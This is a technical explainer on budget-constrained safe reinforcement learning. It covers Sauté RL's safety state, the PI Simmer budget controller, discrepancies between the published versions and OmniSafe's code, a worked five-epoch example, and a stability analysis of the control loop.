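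A very large penalty can cause problems. On the double pendulum with a budget of 40, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes with unusually high safety cost, but more of these outliers appeared at 10,000 and 100,000. Sootla and colleagues suspect numerical problems, because the ordinary task cost of a step was between 0 and 1. The differences were small, and the researchers used a penalty of 200 in their other double-pendulum runs.

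They also removed $z$ from the policy's inputs while keeping the penalty. On the double pendulum, the agent used much less of its budget and did the task much worse. On a single-pendulum task, removing $z$ did little harm. The test episodes for that task all started near the same position, so the remaining budget was similar at the same point in every episode and $z$ added little information. An engineer who tests from only one starting position could easily conclude that the safety state is unnecessary.

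*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) extends the safety state to language models as they generate text. It also aims for safety with probability one and does not use a multiplier.

### Average limits: informing a Lagrangian learner

For an average limit, the agent keeps its normal reward, and the Lagrange multiplier works as before. The policy just receives $z$ as an additional input. The constraint becomes $\mathbb{E}_\pi[z_T] \ge 0$, which is equivalent to the original average limit by the formula for $z_T$.

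The multiplier has a drawback that the safety state alone does not remove. Every time it changes, the agent's objective changes too, and its estimates of future reward become out of date. Sauté RL avoids this because its reward function stays fixed, but its penalty sets in abruptly. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, combine a fixed reward function with a gentler penalty. They reverse the sign of the safety state, so that it rises with overspending, and define

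$$\tilde r_t = r_t + \Phi(z_t) - \Phi(z_{t+1}) .$$

The function $\Phi$ is zero when the agent has not overspent. As the overspend grows, $\Phi$ first curves upwards and then becomes a straight line, so the penalty for one step never exceeds a fixed multiple of that step's overspending. A step that reduces an existing overspend gives the agent some reward back. Over a whole run, the differences in $\Phi$ between steps cancel, leaving the total reward minus $\Phi$ at the final overspend.

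Yu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, both the lost reward and the total violation grow roughly as $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps. Their theorem covers problems with finitely many states and a known cost function. It still allows the agent to exceed the budget early if it compensates later, so it cannot replace Sauté RL where every episode must be safe.

### Tests of the safety state alone

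Sootla and colleagues ran two experiments on average limits with and without $z$. One used a simulated pendulum that has to swing from hanging to upright. The safety cost applied in a range of angles on one side, so the safe solution was to swing up from the other. Every version used Lagrangian PPO with the same settings, mostly the defaults of an existing code library. The researchers trained with three random seeds and averaged return and cost over 100 episodes.

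The version with $z$ is the pendulum agent mentioned earlier, which hardly needed a budget schedule. Without $z$, the algorithm had trouble converging. Sootla and colleagues concede that tuning could improve the version without $z$, so the result mainly shows that the safety state lets the algorithm work without tuning.

The other experiment, static point goal, placed one large hazard zone between a robot and its goal. It used the PID Lagrangian method of Stooke and colleagues. Over three runs, adding $z$ made training steadier and the final policies safer. The safety state therefore seems to help even when a better controller manages the multiplier.

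Sootla and colleagues attribute both results to when the agent receives information about its safety cost. The agent meets the hazard only occasionally, and without $z$ it learns about a violation only after the episode, whereas with $z$ it can observe at every step how close it is to the limit. This explanation fits the theory for average limits, in which $z$ helps learning but is not strictly necessary.

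Each experiment used only three seeds, and the static point goal task closely resembles the crossing-routes example that motivated the method. On the standard Safety Gym tasks, Sootla and colleagues compared an agent that had both the safety state and a budget schedule with one that had neither, so we cannot tell from those results how much the safety state contributed.

### How a new budget reaches the policy

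When the controller sets a new budget $d_{k+1}$, every episode of the next epoch starts with $z_0 = d_{k+1}$, so the policy's input changes before training updates any weights.

The policy may still respond poorly to values of $z$ it did not see in training. Leaving discounting aside, a robot trained only with a budget of 10 has never observed a $z$ above 10. If the budget rises to 15, the robot starts at a $z$ it has never seen and reaches familiar values only after five unsafe steps. This is a reason to limit the size of each budget change, apart from any concern about the controller.

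In *Sauté RL*, Sootla and colleagues tested trained policies on new budgets. Policies trained with a budget of 60 performed about as well at 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, although some episodes were outliers. Policies trained on random budgets between 5 and 100 stayed within the limits more reliably. However, random budgets cannot replace a strict start, because they expose an untrained agent to loose budgets from the first epoch. The tests also used fully trained policies, whereas PI Simmer changes the budget while the policy is still learning.

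The scale of $z$ matters too. Sauté RL divides the safety state by the budget to keep the network's input in a convenient range:

$$z_0 = 1, \qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t/d}{\gamma} .$$

This works well for a fixed budget, but if the budget changes, the robot cannot detect the change at the start of the episode. The value starts at 1 whether the budget is 10 or 25, and only its rate of decline differs, at 0.1 or 0.04 per unsafe step. Dividing the remaining budget by a fixed upper budget avoids this problem. With an upper budget of 25, a budget of 10 gives a starting value of 0.4 and a budget of 15 gives 0.6.

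OmniSafe computes this starting value in its version of Simmer, but its documented code applies it only when the program explicitly resets the environment. When one episode ends and another begins automatically, the code sets $z$ to 1. It also divides costs by the current budget instead of the upper one. Without discounting, a robot with a budget of 10 uses up its $z$ in 4 unsafe steps if $z$ starts at 0.4, and in 10 if it starts at 1. Anyone who uses this code with a changing budget should first make the starting value and the divisor consistent.

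### Rescaling the budget for discounting

If the designer sets a budget as a plain count of unsafe steps but the safety state discounts costs, the budget needs converting. OmniSafe assumes that the agent spreads its cost evenly, at $d/T$ per step. The discounted total is then

$$\tilde d = \frac{d}{T} \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t = d\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{(1-\gamma)\,T} .$$

For a budget of 25 over 1,000 steps with $\gamma = 0.99$, the conversion factor is almost exactly 0.1, and the rescaled budget is about 2.5. The library multiplies the measured episode cost by the same factor before passing it to the controller. An episode with 40 unsafe steps has a rescaled cost of 4.0, and its error against the budget is −1.5 instead of −15.

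The designer must set the controller's step limit in these smaller units. By default, OmniSafe lets the budget change by up to 1 per epoch, which here amounts to 10 unsafe steps, so the budget could rise from 10 to 25 unsafe steps in two epochs. To allow a change of only one unsafe step per epoch, the limit would have to be 0.1. The proportional and integral gains can stay the same, because the error and the budget change both shrink by the same factor, but only if the designer rescales every quantity in the loop. Comparing a rescaled budget of 2.5 with a raw cost of 25 would produce an error of −22.5 for an agent that is exactly on budget.

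The conversion is accurate only when costs are spread evenly. With $\gamma = 0.99$, if the robot enters the hazard zone at the start of the episode, $z$ becomes negative on the third unsafe step. If it stays out for the first 367 steps, $z$ grows about 40-fold, and the robot can then stay in the zone for the remaining 633 steps without $z$ becoming negative. The controller would record a cost of 63.3 for this episode against a budget of 2.5 and tighten the budget sharply, although the agent had received no penalty.

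A discount factor closer to 1 reduces the distortion. At 0.9999, the rescaled budget is 23.8. Setting $\gamma$ to exactly 1 would make the formula divide zero by zero, so users of this code have to choose a value just below 1.

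## Computing the next budget from the measured cost

After each epoch, PI Simmer's controller takes the measured cost $C_k$ and returns the budget for the next epoch. Sootla and colleagues give a basic version with only proportional and integral terms, and a full version that adds smoothing and an anti-windup term. With $d_k^{\text{ref}}$ for the reference value in epoch $k$, the full version is

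$$e_k = d_k^{\text{ref}} - C_k, \qquad w_k = (1-\tau)\,w_{k-1} + \tau e_k,$$

$$u_k^{\text{raw}} = K_p w_k + K_i \sum_{i=k-T_i}^{k} w_i + K_{aw}\,\big(u_{k-1} - u_{k-1}^{\text{raw}}\big),$$

$$u_k = \mathrm{clip}\big(u_k^{\text{raw}},\, -\delta d,\, \delta d\big), \qquad d_{k+1} = d_k + u_k .$$

The first line turns the cost into a smoothed error $w_k$. The second computes the controller's initial change to the budget, $u_k^{\text{raw}}$. The third limits this change to the largest permitted step and adds the result to the budget.

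### From episode costs to one number

PPO collects an epoch's episodes before it updates the policy, so a new budget affects the cost of the first epoch that uses it only through the safety state. The budget also affects the network's weights, but that effect first appears in the cost of the next epoch.

The controller then needs a single statistic for the epoch, either the mean for an average limit or the maximum for a probability-one limit. For example, the robot with two routes had episode costs of 0, 0, 0 and 100, so its mean is 25 and its maximum is 100. With a reference of 25 and no earlier errors, a controller that uses the mean leaves the budget unchanged, while one that uses the maximum has an error of −75 and will probably tighten the budget by the largest permitted step. The maximum also tends to rise with the number of episodes in an epoch, so a larger batch can raise the measured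 cost even when the policy is no less safe.

Sootla and colleagues compute the statistic over the epoch's data set. On-policy algorithms such as PPO empty that data set at every epoch, but it can grow with off-policy algorithms, which learn from old experience as well as new. The maximum over a growing data set never falls, so one bad episode at the start could keep the error negative for the rest of training. With an off-policy algorithm, the designer should compute the statistic from the new episodes only.

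At this step, the printed algorithm writes the statistic as $\hat g(z_T)$, where $z_T$ is the budget left at the end of an episode. Taken literally, this gives the error the wrong sign. Suppose the budget and the reference are both 20 and the cost is 34. Without discounting, $z_T = 20 - 34 = -14$, and the error would be $20 - (-14) = +34$, so the controller would loosen the budget after a violation. Taking the maximum of $z_T$ would also select the safest episode of the epoch instead of the worst.

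The statistic must therefore represent cost. The text accompanying the algorithm defines the error as the reference minus the cost, and the corresponding quantity in the description of Q Simmer is the maximum accumulated cost. A programmer who stored only $z_T$ can recover each episode's undiscounted cost as $d_k - z_T$.

### Smoothing the error

The smoothed error is a running average in which older errors count for less. Repeated substitution gives

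$$w_k = \tau\,\big(e_k + (1-\tau)\,e_{k-1} + (1-\tau)^2 e_{k-2} + \dots\big).$$

With $\tau = 0.9$, the current error has a weight of 0.9, the previous one 0.09 and the one before that 0.009. Setting $\tau = 1$ removes the smoothing.

Sootla and colleagues call this step a low-pass filter because it lets slow trends through and damps fast fluctuations. The cost of an epoch is partly luck, especially when the statistic is a maximum over a few dozen episodes, and smoothing limits how far one unlucky epoch can move the budget. It also delays the response to a real rise in cost. For the pendulum task, they chose $\tau = 0.995$ so that the controller would react to most violations. At that value the previous error gets only about 0.5% of the weight, so the filter barely smooths the error.

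### The three terms and the step limit

The proportional and integral terms are the same as in an ordinary PI controller, except that the integral term uses only the last $T_i + 1$ smoothed errors. With $K_p = 0.1$, a smoothed error of −10 gives a proportional term of −1.

The anti-windup term is zero unless the step limit clipped the previous request. If the controller requested −1.5 and the limit reduced it to −1, the difference is +0.5, and a gain of $K_{aw} = 0.1$ adds 0.05 to the next request. The term therefore weakens the next request if it has the same sign as the clipped one. It does not change the errors stored in the integral sum.

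The step limit $\delta d$ prevents one extreme epoch from moving the budget far.

The reference schedule affects the budget only through the error. When the schedule rises from 15 to 20, the error is five units higher than it would otherwise have been. If the agent's cost is low enough, this raises the budget over the following epochs rather than all at once.

### A worked example

Suppose the reference stays at 20 and the budget starts at 20. The agent's costs over five epochs are 34, 27, 22, 18 and 15. The settings are $\tau = 0.9$, $K_p = 0.1$, $K_i = 0.02$, $K_{aw} = 0.1$ and $\delta d = 1$. The sum includes all errors so far, and every stored value starts at zero.

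| Epoch | Cost | $e$ | $w$ | Proportional | Integral | Anti-windup | Requested | Applied | Next budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | −14 | −12.60 | −1.260 | −0.252 | 0 | −1.512 | −1 | 19.00 |
| 2 | 27 | −7 | −7.56 | −0.756 | −0.403 | +0.051 | −1.108 | −1 | 18.00 |
| 3 | 22 | −2 | −2.56 | −0.256 | −0.454 | +0.011 | −0.699 | −0.699 | 17.30 |
| 4 | 18 | +2 | +1.54 | +0.154 | −0.423 | 0 | −0.269 | −0.269 | 17.03 |
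| 5 | 15 | +5 | +4.65 | +0.465 | −0.330 | 0 | +0.135 | +0.135 | 17.17 |

In the first epoch the error is −14, but the smoothed error is −12.6 because the filter starts from zero. The proportional and integral terms add up to a cut of 1.512, which the step limit reduces to 1. In the second epoch the anti-windup term offsets a tenth of the 0.512 that the limit removed. The computed cut still exceeds the limit, so the budget falls by 1 again. From the third epoch on, the computed changes are small enough for the controller to apply in full.

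In the fourth epoch, the budget falls again even though the cost, 18, is below the reference. The proportional term is now positive, but the smoothed errors from the first three epochs add up to −22.7, and the new error of +1.54 hardly changes that sum. The negative integral term therefore outweighs the proportional term, which alone would have raised the budget by 0.15. The budget does not rise until the fifth epoch, when the cost is five units below the reference, and it then rises by only 0.135.

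This caution is reasonable up to a point. One epoch below the reference is weak evidence that the agent has become safe, and an agent with a cost of 18 was still exceeding its actual training budget of 17.30. But if the agent has learned to avoid the hazard, the old errors keep the budget unnecessarily low.

For the pendulum task, Sootla and colleagues used $K_p = 0.01$, $K_i = 0.005$, $K_{aw} = 0.01$ and $\tau = 0.995$. With these settings and the same five costs, no request would reach a limit of 1, and the budget would drop only to 19.37. The budget would fall in all five epochs, including the last, because past errors have more weight relative to the current one. This is because $K_i$ is half of $K_p$ instead of a fifth.

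The costs in the example are invented and do not change with the budget. In real training, lowering the budget would usually change later costs.

### Differences between the published versions

Sootla and colleagues give the update as a basic algorithm, a full algorithm, and a list of formulas in the appendix. These three versions differ, and OmniSafe implements a fourth.

| | Basic algorithm | Full algorithm | Appendix formulas | OmniSafe |
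|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Schedule | Schedule | Current budget | Current budget |
| Error in the two main terms | Raw | Smoothed | Raw | Smoothed |
| Smoothing weight | None | On the new error | On the new error, but no term uses the result | On the old error |
| Errors in the sum | Last $T_i + 1$ | Last $T_i + 1$ | Last $T_i + 1$ | Last 10 |
| Anti-windup term | None | Yes, gain $K_{aw}$ | Yes, gain $K_{aw}$ | Yes, under the name "derivative", gain `kd` |
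| Step limit | $\delta d$ | $\delta d$ | $\delta d$ | 1 by default |
| Range of the budget | No limit | No limit | No limit | From 0.000001 to an upper budget |

The next table shows which differences matter. It gives the budget that each version computes after each epoch from the example's five costs. OmniSafe appears twice, once with its smoothing weight, `polyak`, set to 0.1, which matches $\tau = 0.9$, and once with `polyak` set to 0.9, the value of $\tau$ copied unchanged.

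| After epoch | Basic | Full | Appendix formulas | OmniSafe, 0.1 | OmniSafe, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.00 | 19.00 | 19.00 | 19.00 | 19.83 |
| 2 | 18.00 | 18.00 | 18.00 | 18.00 | 19.57 |
| 3 | 17.34 | 17.30 | 17.10 | 17.07 | 19.26 |
| 4 | 17.12 | 17.03 | 16.47 | 16.40 | 18.95 |
| 5 | 17.30 | 17.17 | 16.11 | 16.00 | 18.67 |

With so little smoothing, using the raw or the smoothed error makes little difference, and the basic and full algorithms end with budgets only 0.13 apart. The choice of reference matters more. The versions that compare the cost with the current budget end more than a unit lower, because each budget cut also lowers the reference for the next cost.

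The appendix formulas never use the smoothed error $w_k$ after computing it, so $\tau$ would have no effect if they were right. But Sootla and colleagues compared five values of $\tau$ between 0.001 and 1 and found clear differences in both the budgets and the number of violations. Their code must therefore have used the smoothed error somewhere, as the full algorithm does.

The evidence on the reference is less clear. Sootla and colleagues report that small values of $\tau$ kept the budget close to the schedule. Under any of the printed versions, a small $\tau$ should make the controller barely react, leaving the budget near its starting value while the schedule moves away from it. Their code may have added each correction to the scheduled budget instead of the previous budget, which could explain the result.

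The versions also differ on how far the budget can fall. The outer decision problem that PI Simmer is meant to solve keeps the budget between its starting value and the target, but none of the printed updates includes this limit. In the worked example, this limit would have blocked every cut, because the budget began at the lowest value allowed. Without a lower limit, the budget could fall below zero, and Sauté PPO would then penalise every step from the start of the episode.

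### The OmniSafe controller

*OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the library, lists two versions of Simmer, PPOSimmerPID and TRPOSimmerPID. PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative, but the part that the code calls the derivative is the anti-windup term. It equals the gain `kd` times the difference between the previous applied change and the previous requested change, whereas a derivative term would depend on how the error has changed since the last epoch. A user who knows that PI Simmer has no derivative term might reasonably set `kd` to zero, which would switch off the protection against windup.

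OmniSafe's anti-windup term also accounts for more than the corresponding term in the full algorithm. OmniSafe first limits the step, then limits the budget to its permitted range, and stores the change that remains after both. For example, if the budget is already at its upper limit and the controller requests an increase of 0.5, the applied change is zero, and the anti-windup term lowers the next request.

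The reversed smoothing weight is the easiest difference to miss and can have the largest effect. OmniSafe computes

$$w_k = p\,w_{k-1} + (1-p)\,e_k ,$$

where $p$ is the `polyak` setting. The full algorithm puts $\tau$ on the new error, so the two match only when $p = 1 - \tau$. Sootla and colleagues themselves describe their filter as a Polyak update, which makes it natural to copy their value of $\tau$ into the setting of that name.

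With the published value of 0.995, the mistake replaces almost no smoothing with smoothing over about 200 epochs, after which an error still has 37 percent of its original weight. Sootla and colleagues kept each budget in their Safety Gym schedule for the same number of epochs. In the first epoch of the example, the full algorithm with $\tau = 0.995$ would turn the error of −14 into −13.93. OmniSafe with `polyak` at 0.995 would turn it into −0.07, and with the example's gains the budget would fall only from 20 to 19.99 after an epoch with a cost of 34. The budget would therefore barely respond at first to the early burst of violations that PI Simmer is meant to reduce.

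Sootla and colleagues provide some evidence of how such a controller behaves over a whole run. One of the settings they tested, $\tau = 0.005$, corresponds to a `polyak` value of 0.995. Their runs with $\tau$ at 0.001 or 0.005 kept violating the constraint throughout training, while runs with $\tau$ close to 1 violated it less often. They recommend starting with large values of $\tau$, which means small values of `polyak`.

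The example shows the same fault on a smaller scale. With `polyak` at 0.9, the budget falls by just 0.17 after the worst epoch. It then falls by 0.28 after the best epoch, when the cost is 15, because earlier errors still dominate the filter.

OmniSafe's controller uses no reference schedule. Its adapter, the code that connects the controller to the environment, passes it only the current budget and the episode cost. The user chooses a starting budget and an upper budget, and the budget rises when the episode cost is below the current budget. Like Q Simmer, this method spares the designer from deciding when to raise the reference, but it also removes any planned pace for raising the budget.

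The gains and the smoothing weight come from the controller's section of the configuration. OmniSafe stores its default configurations in YAML files, a plain-text format for settings. Changing the step limit or the number of errors in the sum requires editing the code. The adapter creates the controller without passing a step limit, so the default of 1 applies, and the number of errors is fixed at ten. The controller also accepts a history length, 100 by default, but this sets the length of a log of past errors and does not affect the integral term.

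The lower limit of 0.000001 keeps the budget positive, which matters because the code divides costs by the current budget. But a budget that small is dangerous, because one unsafe step with a cost of 1 would take $z$ to about minus one million, far outside the normal range for a network input. A rescaled budget of 2.5, like the one for 25 unsafe steps at $\gamma = 0.99$, can reach the lower limit in three full steps.

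Ji and colleagues report testing the library's algorithms to confirm that the results were consistent with the original papers. Such a test compares returns and costs at the end of training, so two controllers with different update rules can both pass it.

### Reproducing the published controller

The original code for PI Simmer is public in *Sauté and Simmer RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), the repository for the Sauté RL and Simmer papers. PI Simmer is listed as experiment 14, a pendulum that has to swing upright. It trains the agent with TRPO, an older relative of PPO that limits how much the policy can change in one update, but the Simmer paper describes PI Simmer as a scheduler for a PPO-based algorithm. Running experiment 14 may therefore not reproduce the published curves exactly, even if the controller is the same.

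Copying gains from the paper also requires care. Its settings for the pendulum controller give the three gains and $\tau$ but omit $T_i$ and $\delta d$, which both affect the result. The appendix also lists $K_p$ and $K_i$ for the Safety Gym tasks, such as 5 and 0.05 for the point robot's Goal task, but these gains are for the PID Lagrangian method, because the Safety Gym runs had no budget controller. With a proportional gain of 5, PI Simmer would compute a change of 5 for every unit of smoothed error, and almost every epoch would hit the step limit.

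A programmer can check most of these details before training by feeding the five example costs to the controller and comparing the budgets with the table above. The check should call the controller directly because OmniSafe's adapter rescales costs for discounting. If the first budget is 21, the error has the wrong sign, and if it is 19.83, the smoothing weight is reversed. The third budget will be about 17.3 if the code uses a fixed reference and about 17.1 if it uses the current budget as the reference.

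## Choosing the reference value and checking that the loop is stable

Some published versions of PI Simmer compare the measured cost with a scheduled value, and others compare it with the current budget. This choice changed the final budget by only about one unit in the five-epoch example, but over hundreds of epochs it can determine whether the budget settles.

### A toy model of the agent

A real agent is too complicated to analyse by hand, but a toy model shows the main effects. Suppose the cost in each epoch depends only on that epoch's budget, along a straight line:

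$$C_k = a\,d_k + b .$$

The slope $a$ is how much the cost rises for each extra unit of budget, and $b$ is what the cost would be at a budget of zero. With $a = 0.8$ and $b = 2$, a budget of 10 gives a cost of 10, and a budget of 25 gives a cost of 22.

The slope is 0 for an agent whose cost doesn't depend on its budget, and near 1, with $b$ near 0, for a Lagrangian learner that uses its whole budget. The Safety Gym runs of Sootla and colleagues with a rising schedule came close to the second case, with a final mean cost between 24.4 and 26.0 in five of six tasks, against a budget of 25. But those agents had trained for many epochs at that budget, so the response within one epoch of a change is probably weaker.

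To begin with, the controller has only a proportional term with gain $K$, and nothing limits the budget or its changes.

### A scheduled value as the reference

Let the schedule hold the reference at $r$. The update is then

$$d_{k+1} = d_k + K\,(r - a\,d_k - b) .$$

The budget stops changing when the error is zero, which happens at $d^* = (r-b)/a$. Subtracting $d^*$ from both sides gives

$$d_{k+1} - d^* = (1 - aK)\,(d_k - d^*) .$$

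Each epoch multiplies the difference between the budget and $d^*$ by $1 - aK$, so the budget converges to $d^*$ when $aK$ is between 0 and 2. If $aK$ is below 1, the budget approaches $d^*$ from one side. If $aK$ is between 1 and 2, the budget crosses $d^*$ every epoch and lands closer each time. If $aK$ is above 2, it still crosses every epoch but lands farther away each time.

With $a = 0.8$, $b = 2$ and a reference of 20, the budget settles at 22.5. If the budget starts at 10 and $K$ is 0.1, the first error is 10 and the next budget is 11. The budget's distance from 22.5 then halves about every 8 epochs. With $K = 0.01$, it halves every 86 epochs.

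The budget settles above 20 because the controller uses the scheduled value as a setpoint for the cost. When the schedule reaches the target of 25, the model's budget moves toward 28.75, which is above the cost limit for the finished agent. Capping the budget at the target would hold it at 25 and leave the cost at 22.

Some agents have no usable resting point. If the reference is below the lowest cost the agent can reach, $d^*$ is negative. If the robot takes 5 unsafe steps regardless of its budget, a reference of 25 makes the budget increase indefinitely.

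A scheduled reference is useful when the designer wants the cost itself to follow a plan. For example, an operator might accept 10 unsafe steps per episode from a physical robot in the first week of training and 15 in the second.

### The current budget as the reference

If the reference is the current budget, the error is $d_k - C_k = (1-a)\,d_k - b$, and the update becomes

$$d_{k+1} = \big(1 + K(1-a)\big)\,d_k - K b .$$

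The error is zero at $b/(1-a)$, but for a slope below 1 this balance point is unstable. The distance from it grows by the factor $1 + K(1-a)$ every epoch. With $a = 0.8$ and $b = 2$ the balance point is 10, and a gain of 0.1 gives these results:

| Starting budget | Cost | Error | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8.4 | −0.4 | The budget falls and reaches 0 after 82 epochs |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | The budget stays at 10 |
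| 12 | 11.6 | +0.4 | The budget climbs and reaches 25 after 102 epochs |

In the first and last rows, the budget keeps moving until it hits a cap or a floor. The balance point is stable if the slope is above 1 and $K(a-1)$ is below 2.

The upward runaway can be useful because it raises the budget to a cap at the target without a schedule. The controller can also delay raising the budget while the agent is still unsafe. Suppose the slope is 0.2 throughout training, and $b$ is 30 at first and 2 later. The balance point starts at 37.5, so any budget up to 25 falls. It later drops to 2.5, so a budget of 10 climbs.

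This works only if the floor is high enough. The floor in OmniSafe is nearly zero, and the unsafe early epochs could push the budget down to it. Later in training, the agent would still have a cost of 2 at that budget, so the error would stay negative and the budget would never rise again. Setting the floor at the starting budget of 10 prevents this.

When an agent uses exactly its budget ($a = 1$ and $b = 0$), the error consists only of noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5 and $K$ is 0.01, the budget moves randomly, typically by about 1.4 units in 800 epochs, so it would not get from 10 to 25. Using the current budget as the reference therefore suits agents that leave part of their budget unused, but it is a poor choice for a Lagrangian learner whose mean cost settles at the limit.

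### What the integral term adds

Adding up the changes over $N$ epochs gives the budget as

$$d_N = d_0 + K \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} e_k .$$

The "proportional" gain therefore already acts as an integral gain on the budget's level. An integral term over all past errors adds a second integration, because the budget then contains a sum of running sums of the error.

To find when this loop is stable, return to the scheduled reference and let $x_k = d_k - d^*$, so that $e_k = -a x_k$. Subtracting the update for one epoch from the update for the next removes the long sum and leaves

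$$x_{k+1} - (2 - aK_p - aK_i)\,x_k + (1 - aK_p)\,x_{k-1} = 0 .$$

Solutions have the form $z^k$, where $z$ is a root of

$$z^2 - (2 - aK_p - aK_i)\,z + (1 - aK_p) = 0 .$$

The deviation dies out when both roots have absolute value below 1. For a quadratic $z^2 + pz + q$ this requires $1+p+q > 0$, $1-p+q > 0$ and $|q| < 1$. With a positive slope, these conditions reduce to

$$K_p > 0, \qquad K_i > 0, \qquad 2aK_p + aK_i < 4 .$$

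If $K_p$ is zero, the product of the roots is 1, so oscillations never die out. If the reference is the current budget, $a - 1$ replaces $a$ in the quadratic, and no pair of positive gains makes the loop stable when the slope is below 1.

Sootla and colleagues used $K_p = 0.01$ and $K_i = 0.005$ on the pendulum. With a slope of 1, the third condition becomes $0.025 < 4$, so the loop is stable by a wide margin. However, the roots are complex, with absolute value $\sqrt{0.99} \approx 0.995$ and angle 0.0707 radians. The budget therefore oscillates with a period of $2\pi/0.0707 \approx 89$ epochs, and each swing is 64 percent as large as the one a cycle earlier.

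Suppose $b$ is 0, the budget starts at 10 and the reference is 25. The budget passes 25 after about 21 epochs, peaks at 37 in epoch 42, then falls to 15 by epoch 86. At the peak, the model's agent averages 37 unsafe steps against a limit of 25, although the budget never changes by more than 1 in an epoch.

This slow oscillation is a known fault in process control. Skogestad, in *PID tuning using the SIMC rule*, traces it to two integrators in series and gives a condition for avoiding it. In the notation of the toy model, the condition is

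$$\frac{a K_p^2}{K_i} \ge 4 .$$

The pendulum gains give 0.02. Skogestad notes that when the liquid level in a tank oscillates, the operator often lowers the controller gain and makes the oscillation worse. Lowering PI Simmer's gains can have the same effect, because halving both gains halves the left side of the condition. Sootla and colleagues recommend low values for both gains to avoid overreaction. With a long error sum, that advice is safe only if $K_i$ falls at least as fast as the square of $K_p$.

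A second integration can be useful. In *The SIMC method for smooth PID controller tuning*, Skogestad and Grimholt (2011) explain that controllers for slow processes recover poorly from a lasting disturbance if their integral action is too weak, so they strengthen it until just before slow oscillations begin. In the budget loop, a reference that rises every epoch acts much like a lasting disturbance. If it rises by $s$ per epoch, a purely proportional controller settles at an error of $s/(aK)$. For a rise of 15 units over 600 epochs, with a slope of 1 and a gain of 0.01, the cost stays 2.5 units below the reference. An unlimited integral term would remove this gap, but the gap is safe here because the cost is below the reference.

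### How many errors to sum

Summing only the last ten errors removes the slow oscillation in the model. When the error changes slowly, this sum is about ten times the current error, so the integral term acts like an extra proportional gain of $10 \times 0.005 = 0.05$. Older errors do not accumulate. The next table compares different sums for the same gains, a slope of 1, and a budget that starts at 10 with a reference of 25.

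| Errors in the sum | Path of the budget |
|---|---|
| None | No overshoot; within 1 unit of 25 after 270 epochs |
| Last 10 | No overshoot; within 1 unit of 25 after about 36 epochs |
| Last 50 | Unstable; swings eventually double about every 70 epochs |
| All | Peaks at 37; swings take about 540 epochs to shrink below 1 unit |

In the model, the loop becomes unstable once the sum covers 34 errors, so the 50-error sum in the third row is unstable even though it lies between 10 and all of them. That sum reflects, on average, the agent's state about 25 epochs ago. By the time it changes sign, the budget has gone far past its resting point.

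The paper does not give the length of the sum, so anyone who copies the pendulum gains has to choose one. OmniSafe's value of ten works well here with a scheduled reference, but it does not stabilise the library's own loop, which uses the current budget as its reference.

### Average tracking

The formula for $d_N$ also leads to a result that does not depend on the toy model. For a controller with only a proportional term and no clipping, rearranging it gives

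$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} e_k = \frac{d_N - d_0}{K N} .$$

The mean error equals the total change in the budget divided by $KN$, regardless of how the agent behaves. If the budget rises by 15 over 800 epochs with $K = 0.01$, the mean error is $15/8 \approx 1.9$. A schedule with 200 epochs each at 10, 15, 20 and 25 has a mean of 17.5, so the mean cost must have been about $17.5 - 1.9 = 15.6$.

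Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani (2025), in *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning*, prove the same identity for gradient descent with a constant step size. Here the parameter replaces the budget, and the gradient replaces the negated error. They use the identity to correct biased predictions without assumptions about how the data arise. They also show that the average gradient tends to zero exactly when the parameter grows more slowly than the number of steps.

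The identity alone does not keep the budget from growing. In the earlier example of the robot with 5 unsafe steps and a reference of 25, the budget rises by 160 over 800 epochs with $K = 0.01$, and the formula correctly gives a mean error of 20. For a single parameter, Angelopoulos and colleagues give a condition that prevents such growth. Translated to budgets, the cost must exceed the reference whenever the budget is above some level, and fall short of it whenever the budget is below some other level. The cost need not change linearly with the budget. If the errors also have a fixed maximum size, the budget stays within bounds and the mean error shrinks in proportion to $1/N$.

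*Momentum Smooths the Path to Gradient Equilibrium* (2026) extends the analysis to updates that reuse past gradients. The extended analysis requires a bound on the total weight that old gradients carry into future updates. Summing only the last ten errors meets this requirement because each error drops out after ten epochs, but an unlimited sum violates it because each error keeps its full weight forever. With the pendulum gains and a ten-error sum, each error has a total weight of $0.01 + 10 \times 0.005 = 0.06$, so the same rise of 15 units implies a mean error of about 0.3 instead of 1.9.

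### A bound for a clipped multiplier

Simsir, Demiray and Oguz (2026), in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*, prove a related bound for a controller that adjusts a penalty instead of a budget. Their algorithm subtracts a penalty from the reward when it predicts that the agent will soon incur a cost. A multiplier $\lambda$ scales the penalty and follows the rule

$$\lambda_{j+1} = \mathrm{clip}\Big(\lambda_j + \eta\,\frac{\hat J_j - d}{d},\; 0,\; \lambda_{\max}\Big),$$

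where $\hat J_j$ is a recent average of episode costs and $\eta$ is the step size. Let $v_j$ be the amount that the upper limit cuts off in update $j$. Adding up the updates as before gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=0}^{N-1} \hat J_j \;\le\; d + \frac{d}{\eta N}\Big(\lambda_{\max} - \lambda_0 + \sum_{j=0}^{N-1} v_j\Big) .$$

The result is an inequality because clipping the multiplier at zero can only raise it, so the proof can drop the clipping term. Clipping at the upper cap weakens the bound, but if the multiplier never reaches that cap, the permitted excess over the budget shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. For PI Simmer, the dangerous limit is the budget's floor, because the cost can stay above the reference indefinitely once the budget can fall no further.

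The strength of the bound depends heavily on the step size. Simsir and colleagues used a budget of 25, a starting multiplier of 0 and a cap of 10. Their navigation runs lasted three million steps, which allows at most 3,000 updates if every episode runs for its full 1,000 steps. With their step size of 0.055 for the CarGoal1 task, the bound limits the mean cost to 26.5, provided the multiplier stays below its cap. With their step size of 0.005 for PointGoal1, the limit is 41.7. These are worst-case limits rather than measured costs, but the second is too loose to guarantee much over a run of that length.

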